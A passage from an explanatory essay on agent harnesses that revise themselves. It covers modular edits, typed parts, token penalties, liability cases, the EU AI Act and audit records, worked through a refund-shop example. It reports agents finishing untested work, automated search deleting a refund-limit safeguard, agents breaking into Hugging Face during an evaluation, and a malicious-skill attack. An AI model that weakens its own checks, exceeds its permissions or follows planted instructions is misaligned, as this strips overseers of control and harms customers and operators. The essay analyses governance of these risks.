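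Three modules passed. One shortened old tool results, another showed files in smaller sections, and the third stopped the agent from finishing until it had changed some code and run a test successfully. For the same problem, the prompt-only method used a written rule against finishing with an empty or untested change. On tasks from a project not used in the search, the share of its runs that ended without a proper check rose from 15% to 30%. In the modular version with Flash, where code enforced the rule, that share fell to zero.

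This design mainly helps an operator learn what each part does, because every module has its own before-and-after result. Those results can mislead when modules interact. For example, a new filter might remove the error message that a new check needs, so the paper also recommends testing the modules together after merging them. The search took 100 runs, compared with 24 for the unrestricted rewrite. The comparison can't show which restriction mattered most, since the modular method also had validation tasks and a token limit.

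### Typed parts

A module can still contain almost any code. *HarnessX* divides a scaffold into smaller parts and attaches each to one of eight points in the agent's work. Each point's type determines what the part receives and may change. For instance, code that runs before a tool may alter the tool's input or its approval, while code that runs at the end of a step may only read. If a part breaks these rules, the run stops with an error. *HarnessX* can also limit a group of conflicting parts to one.

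Because the parts are typed, an operator can list what runs at each point and compare two versions of the configuration exactly. Every edit comes with a manifest that names the changed parts, the intended effect and the tasks likely to improve or get worse. A fixed program checks that the manifest is complete, that the new code runs, and that the agent still solves the tasks it solved before. The system also keeps rejected edits, with the reason each was rejected.

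None of these checks can show whether a valid instruction is good advice. In a test of customer service for a telephone company, the proposer added a reminder to the scaffold in each of five consecutive rounds. The share of conversations that followed the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. The AI critic pointed out that all five edits were the same kind but approved a sixth, because earlier predictions had mostly been right and no test had failed. Compliance then fell to 80.7% and recovered two rounds later, after the proposer replaced the reminders with a structural change.

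The regression check missed the decline partly because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. If the chance of success on one attempt falls from 95% to 70%, the chance of passing this check falls only from 99.75% to 91% (1 − 0.3²). More attempts per task would catch such a decline sooner, but every round would cost more.

*HarnessX* can also keep several versions of the scaffold and send each task to the one that has done best on similar tasks. On GAIA, this setup ended with a success rate of 87.4%, while a single shared scaffold peaked at 73.8% and then fell to 49.5%. The researchers measured these gains on the same tasks they had used for the search. With separate versions, an edit for one kind of task could no longer damage the others, but people have to understand several scaffolds and the rule that chooses between them.

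### Charging for complexity

In the telephone test, nothing discouraged the proposer from adding yet another reminder. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, leave every part of the scaffold editable but make additions harder to keep. Their system limits the number of separate edits in a proposal and lowers that limit as the search goes on. An AI critic rejects edits that contain answers or details specific to the search tasks. If an edit raises the score by more than normal variation would, it must also satisfy

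ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where ΔC is the proportional increase in tokens, ΔS is the gain in score, and the researchers set β₀ and β₁ in advance. Suppose β₀ is 0.05 and β₁ is 0.02 per point. An edit that gains five points may then increase token use by at most 15%. The system also tells the proposer to consider deleting parts that have not recently produced a gain.

Xia and colleagues ran the search on legal work and tested the results on three other benchmarks of office tasks. The table gives average scores and token use with Claude Opus 4.8.

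| Scaffold | Search tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Search without these limits | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The limits lowered the score on the search tasks but raised it elsewhere, which suggests they removed edits that helped only on the search tasks. In the same comparison, *HarnessX*'s scaffold averaged about the same as the starting scaffold on the other benchmarks, and AHE's averaged half a point less. Both systems keep good records of their edits, so an operator could have a full explanation for edits that bring no general benefit.

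RRSI makes it easier to learn what each edit does, because its late proposals each contain few changes. Its history also records the idea behind each edit and the result. But the penalty applies to tokens, which are a poor measure of how hard a scaffold is to understand. A short piece of obscure code may use no tokens, while a sentence in the prompt that explains a rule uses tokens in every run. Comments that the software strips out before the model reads the file would explain the scaffold without using tokens.

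The deletion rule is risky for safeguards. The refund shop's $100 hook never helps the agent resolve a complaint, so a search that scored only resolved complaints could delete it without lowering the score. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends tests that trigger rare failures, so that automated cleaning does not remove the code that handles them.

### Starting with less

An operator can also avoid much of the problem by running a smaller scaffold. There is some evidence that capable models need less support. Wang and colleagues suggest that a basic prompt and a tool for running commands are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, and the 100-line mini-SWE-agent still gets respectable scores. In *HarnessX*, revising the scaffold for simulated household tasks added 44.0 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B but only 11.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had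 started much closer to the maximum.

Weaker models don't always gain more from a scaffold, though. A scaffold that Xia and colleagues developed with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised that model's Terminal-Bench score by 14.1 points and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's by 3.4. An operator who upgrades the model therefore has to remove the scaffold's parts one at a time to see which ones the new model still needs.

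These results give developers a reason to remove parts as models improve, but they don't show that developers do so. The measured trend is mostly towards growth. Qwen Code used over 70% more tokens per task after 35 releases, context files usually shrank only when someone rewrote them, and AHE started with a scaffold that had one simple tool and expanded that tool to 1,364 lines. Automated search also more than doubled token use in Xia and colleagues' experiment when nothing limited it.

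A smaller scaffold makes it easier to know what is in force and means fewer reasons need to be recorded, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent easier to predict. If the shop deletes its instructions for parcels stuck in customs because the new model handles them well, the agent still follows some procedure, now in the model's weights, where nobody can read it. So the shop should not drop the $100 hook just because a better model rarely exceeds the limit.

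### What limits can leave out

People who limit in advance what an agent can revise have to guess which changes will be useful, and may guess wrong. In their puzzle-game experiment, Wang and colleagues also tested agents that could revise only their memory, and not their skills, tools or hooks. An operator might well choose this limit, because memory notes are easy to read. With this limit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3, losing about half of the improvement it had made with full freedom, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 25.9, losing more than two-thirds. In one game, Terra scored 1.5 with memory alone and 100 with full freedom.

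The tests in the SWE-bench Lite experiment may also have rejected a useful module, which raised the agent's limit from 12 turns to 18. It was rejected because the validation score fell and token use exceeded the cap, but with only eight validation tasks, a single failure lowers the score by 12.5 points. The unrestricted version, which allowed 28 turns, solved ten of the 20 tasks from the new project, while the restricted version solved eight. An operator who cared more about solved tasks than cost might have wanted the extra turns.

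This is a good argument against fixing in advance which mechanisms an agent may use, and RRSI's open editing is one response to it. Xu's experiments also let the model edit nearly everything, with a budget for added lines. The argument is much weaker against a fixed grader, fixed permissions and protected logs, because none of the gains described here required the agent to control them. The harm a mistake can do also matters, since a bad refund tool gives away the shop's money while a bad tool in a puzzle game wastes some moves.

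### The three edits at the refund shop

The shop's agent had saved a note favouring immediate refunds, a proposer had loosened the refund tool's description, and a coding assistant had raised the hook's limit for regular customers. The table shows how each design would handle these three changes.

| Design | Memory note | Tool description | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer | Allows it, but protected logs can show which conversations led to it | Allows it | Blocks it if the hook belongs to the layer |
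| Edit records with predictions | Misses it, unless notes count as edits | Records the reason; undoes the edit only if its predictions fail | Records a reason for the five-order threshold |
| Tests before an edit takes effect | Catch it only if notes go through the tests and one involves a signed-for parcel | Catch it if a test customer has no right to a refund | Catch it if a test tries a $150 refund for a regular customer |
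| Typed parts | Accept it as a valid note | Accept it as a valid description | Accept it, but show that an approval rule changed |
| Penalty on tokens | Probably favours it, since quick refunds shorten conversations | Allows it, since the new sentence is shorter | Allows it |
| Smaller scaffold | Prevents it if the shop turns memory off | No effect | No effect |

The fixed layer is the protection for the hook that takes the least work, provided it also applies to the coding assistant. The assistant could still propose the $200 limit, but the finance director would have to approve it. The tool description needs tests that include customers who should not get a refund. If the proposer tests only valid claims that the agent had hesitated over, the looser wording will look like an improvement and the proposer's predictions will come true.

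The memory note is the hardest to catch because the agent writes it during ordinary work. The shop could hold new notes back until they had passed the same tests, but the agent would then learn more slowly and each note would need many test runs. A compromise that needs less testing is to let notes record facts about past cases and to have code check for a signature before any refund for a lost parcel. The note could still make the agent too generous, but it could no longer lead to a refund for a parcel that the customer had signed for.

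## Who answers for behaviour that no person wrote?

Suppose the shop adopted none of these designs and all three edits are in force. A regular customer signed for a $180 coffee machine, left it in a shared hallway and can't find it. The agent promises a full refund, so the customer buys a replacement elsewhere. A manager then notices the case, stops the payment and sends the customer the written policy.

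The shop has to work out who owes the customer money, who can explain the agent's promise, and who could have prevented it. If people had written all of the agent's instructions, the same few employees could probably have answered for all three. When the agent revises its own instructions, the answers involve more people, and some questions may have no answer. The table gives the likely answers, though contracts and national laws vary.

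| Party | Owes the customer money? | Can explain the promise? | Could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Probably not | Knows how it trained the model, but has never seen the shop's notes | Only in general, by training the model to resist misleading notes |
| Scaffold vendor | Probably not, though the shop may have a claim under its contract | Knows how the software loads notes and tool descriptions | Could have made new notes wait for approval |
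| The shop, as operator | Probably | Only as far as its records go | Yes, with a locked hook or a signature check |
| The manager who approved the new tool description | No, but may get the blame | Can repeat the proposer's stated reason | Could have rejected that edit, but never saw the memory note |

### Liable without an explanation

The customer's claim resembles *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It said that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

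The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal decided the case without any information from Air Canada about how the chatbot worked.

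On that reasoning, the shop's written policy would be a poor defence. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the shop could still argue that someone who had signed for the parcel shouldn't have relied on the promise. But a company can evidently be liable for words even if nobody explains them in court.

Liability may also depend on whether a company should have foreseen the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. If courts accept this argument, an operator could be liable for behaviour it didn't foresee, as long as it should have expected harm of that general kind. The case is simpler than the shop's in one respect, because OpenAI both built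 and ran the agents.

### The responsibility gap

A company may have to pay even if nobody there deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would increasingly leave no one to blame. People can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. If the machine works as specified, the operator answers for the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer does.

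A machine that changes its own rules during use breaks this arrangement, because no manual can specify what those rules will be. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

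Matthias also compares types of program by how much control their makers keep. Makers keep the most control over explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct. They keep less over programs written by other programs, because machine-written code comes between the programmer and the product. People can inspect and correct a self-revised scaffold, but a machine wrote it, and a neural network then interprets much of its text. The shop has more control than the owners of the lift because it can read and delete the memory note, but it couldn't have predicted from the note how generous the agent would become.

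Critics reply that an operator who can't predict an agent's individual actions still controls it by deciding whether to run it, what it may do and how closely to watch it. On one version of this view, the agent acts only on authority the shop has lent it, and the shop accepted responsibility for the results before the agent did anything. Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but adds that there might have been no safe alternative. The shop can hardly make that excuse, since it could have turned memory off or referred every refund request to a member of staff.

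Part of the disagreement comes from Matthias mostly treating moral and legal responsibility together. The critics' reply is convincing about who should pay, since a court can order compensation without finding anyone blameworthy, and insurance can spread the cost. It is less convincing about blame when people had no reasonable way to know of the risk, for instance if an automatic update had switched memory on without notice. It also doesn't explain what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people expect such an account when something goes wrong, and that complexity makes it harder to work out who was responsible.

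### Blaming the nearest person

While Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible, Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that people often blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish calls a person a moral crumple zone if they take the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system rather than the person.

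One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. News reports mainly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but also points to the design of the control room and to managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

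In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided against charging the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

At the refund shop, the manager who approved the new tool description could end up in the same position. Investigators looking for a human signature will find the manager's first, because nobody signed the memory note, which may have mattered more. But the approval is weak evidence that the manager had any real control. Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that reviewers who see a long series of harmless requests miss even obvious dangers.

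Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often people blame the wrong person. A reviewer who ignored a clear warning would deserve some of the blame. To judge that fairly, an investigator would need to know what the reviewer saw and how much time they had.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties in advance, mostly according to an organisation's role. It is mainly a set of safety rules that regulators enforce, and most questions of compensation fall under other laws. *Article 3* of the Act defines a provider as an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. If the shop buys a finished agent, the vendor is the provider and the shop is the deployer.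 If the shop builds its own agent around a bought model, it is probably both.

The duties that matter most for self-revision apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or help lenders judge creditworthiness. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, although customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. If the shop bought a second agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the stricter rules would cover that agent because it judges creditworthiness.

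As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the provider of such a system to make it log events automatically, partly to help people notice substantial changes. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, guard against trusting it too readily, and stop it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A shop whose staff can't list the memory notes currently in use would struggle to show that they understand the system well enough to oversee it.

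These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were running late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
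| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. Providers will need a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for these plans.

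### When an edit changes who is responsible

Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider loses that role for the modified system but must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

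A deployer also becomes a provider if it repurposes an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. The shop would become a provider if it told its refund agent to start judging creditworthiness. The vendor would not have to help the shop if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Self-revision makes these rules hard to apply. Suppose the credit agent saves a note that customers in one district often pay late, and then starts refusing people who live there. This could affect the system's compliance, because the high-risk requirements cover accuracy and the risk of discrimination. If the vendor had not planned for such notes, this one could count as a substantial modification. But Article 25 applies to a deployer or other third party that makes the modification. The vendor's software wrote the note while the shop was using it normally, and nobody at either company chose the wording.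 The shop might argue that it modified nothing, while the vendor might argue that the note came from the shop's customers and settings.

It is not yet clear who is responsible. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the research centre CERRE written with support from companies including Apple and Microsoft, reports that in June the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain.

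Whether an edit is substantial depends on its consequences, which a reader often can't judge from the text. The EU's Joint Research Centre has studied a similar problem with modified models. It considers measuring changes in a model's abilities or individual answers, or using indirect measures based on how the model was altered. For scaffolds, an indirect measure such as the number of edited lines would be unreliable, as Qwen Code's releases showed. Comparing answers to the same credit applications before and after the edit would be more informative.

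The Act also requires suppliers of models, tools and other components to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and help they will give. This requirement does not cover tools and components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A shop that installs a free skill may therefore find that nobody is obliged to explain it.

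### Approving changes before anyone has written them

An organisation can avoid a new assessment for every edit if it has planned the changes in advance. The 2024 wording of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, changes to it do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems broad enough to include edits to memory or prompts as well as changes to a model's weights.

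The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. According to FDA guidance, a plan for AI software should describe the intended modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The guidance allows automatic updates and devices that adapt to a particular hospital. But it recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use.

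Limited self-revision could fit either scheme. A provider could specify that the credit agent may reword its messages or adjust one threshold between two values, and test that range beforehand. A search like Xu's, which lets a model rewrite nearly all the control code, fits neither scheme well because nobody can list or assess the changes in advance. A regulator would have to approve the procedure for accepting edits instead of the edits, and neither text clearly allows that.

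Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, give a rule that such a procedure could use. The system accepts a new version only if

D + √(2 ln(KT ÷ δ) ÷ m) < 0

D is the measured change in the error rate, so an improvement makes it negative. K is the number of candidates per round, T is the number of rounds, and m is the number of new test cases per round. If the test cases are independent and the system has not used them before, the chance of ever accepting a version that is worse on average is at most δ.

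Suppose the shop considers one new version of its refund agent each week for a year and accepts a 5% risk of ever making it worse. To approve a version that lowers the measured error rate by just over five percentage points, it would need about 5,560 new complaints every week. With ten candidates a week, it would need about 7,400. Few small shops could follow this rule, though it is cautious and other statistical methods might need fewer complaints.

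The guarantee also covers only the average over the kinds of case seen so far. A version could pass because it handled lost parcels better, even if it also paid more people who had signed for theirs. And the guarantee assumes that the automatic grader is right. If the error rate it measures for each version could be off by up to two points, the measured improvement would have to be four points larger. Wei and colleagues also want a fixed layer that keeps the final grader and the agent's permissions out of the agent's reach.

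### Naming people in advance

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations allocate responsibilities clearly, both internally and with outside suppliers, and choose points at which a person must approve the agent's actions. The refund shop could divide responsibility for its scaffold in the same way. The finance director would be responsible for the refund limit, the head of customer service would be responsible for the policy and the tool description, and one of them would have to read new memory notes every week. If either left, their successor would take over their responsibilities.

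For medicine and public services, Wei and colleagues recommend that qualified professionals check and authorise every revision with serious consequences. They warn that a mistaken preference could otherwise become a lasting rule and repeatedly disadvantage people. Patients and benefit applicants often can't go to another institution, so they also need a way to appeal.

A named owner who lacks the means to do the job will still take the blame for behaviour they could barely control. The head of customer service needs time to read the notes, test results that show how the notes affect the system, and the power to turn memory off.

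### Reconstructing one promise

To find out why the agent promised $180, an investigator would need records that connect the conversation with the edits behind it.

| Question | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| Which version acted? | The model's version, and the exact text, code and settings that the scaffold loaded in that session |
| What happened? | The messages, tool requests, results and hook decisions, with times |
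| Who or what wrote each line? | The person or model behind each edit, the session in which they wrote it, and the request that started it |
| Why did they write it? | The stated reason, the past cases behind it, and test results, including those of rejected versions |
| Who approved it? | The person's name and authority, what they saw, and any warnings they received |
| Who else did it affect? | Other agents that copied the line, and the customers they have served since |

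Wei and colleagues recommend that, for decisions in public services, the record include the version of the rules, the evidence, and how the system came to accept those rules. A list of current files would not be enough, because the agent may have rewritten its notes since the promise. The shop also has to keep transcripts for as long as it keeps the notes made from them. Records that only the operator holds can disappear, as they did when MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the agent's machine.

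The line may also have come from outside the shop. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, describes an attack called ClawHavoc in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a large marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency. The survey treats a skill's origin and assigned level of trust as things an organisation can control. If the shop had recorded only that its agent installed a skill, an investigator could mistake an attacker's instruction for the agent's own idea.

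Even complete records show only what was in the prompt, not which line caused the promise. To test the memory note, the investigator could replay the complaint many times with and without it. Suppose the agent promises a refund in 90% of runs with the note and 30% without. Then the chance that this promise depended on the note is at least (90 − 30) ÷ 90, or about 67%. That might persuade a court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but it would not prove what happened in this conversation. The replay also requires the same model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

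Once the shop has found the cause, it still has to repair the damage. Wei and colleagues point out that a rollback must also cover any skills, memories and stored copies derived from the bad edit. If teams share a faulty procedure, someone has to find everyone who used it and investigate any unauthorised actions. Restoring the software can't undo what the agent has already done. A patient can't get back a missed chance of treatment, and the shop's customer has already paid for another coffee machine.
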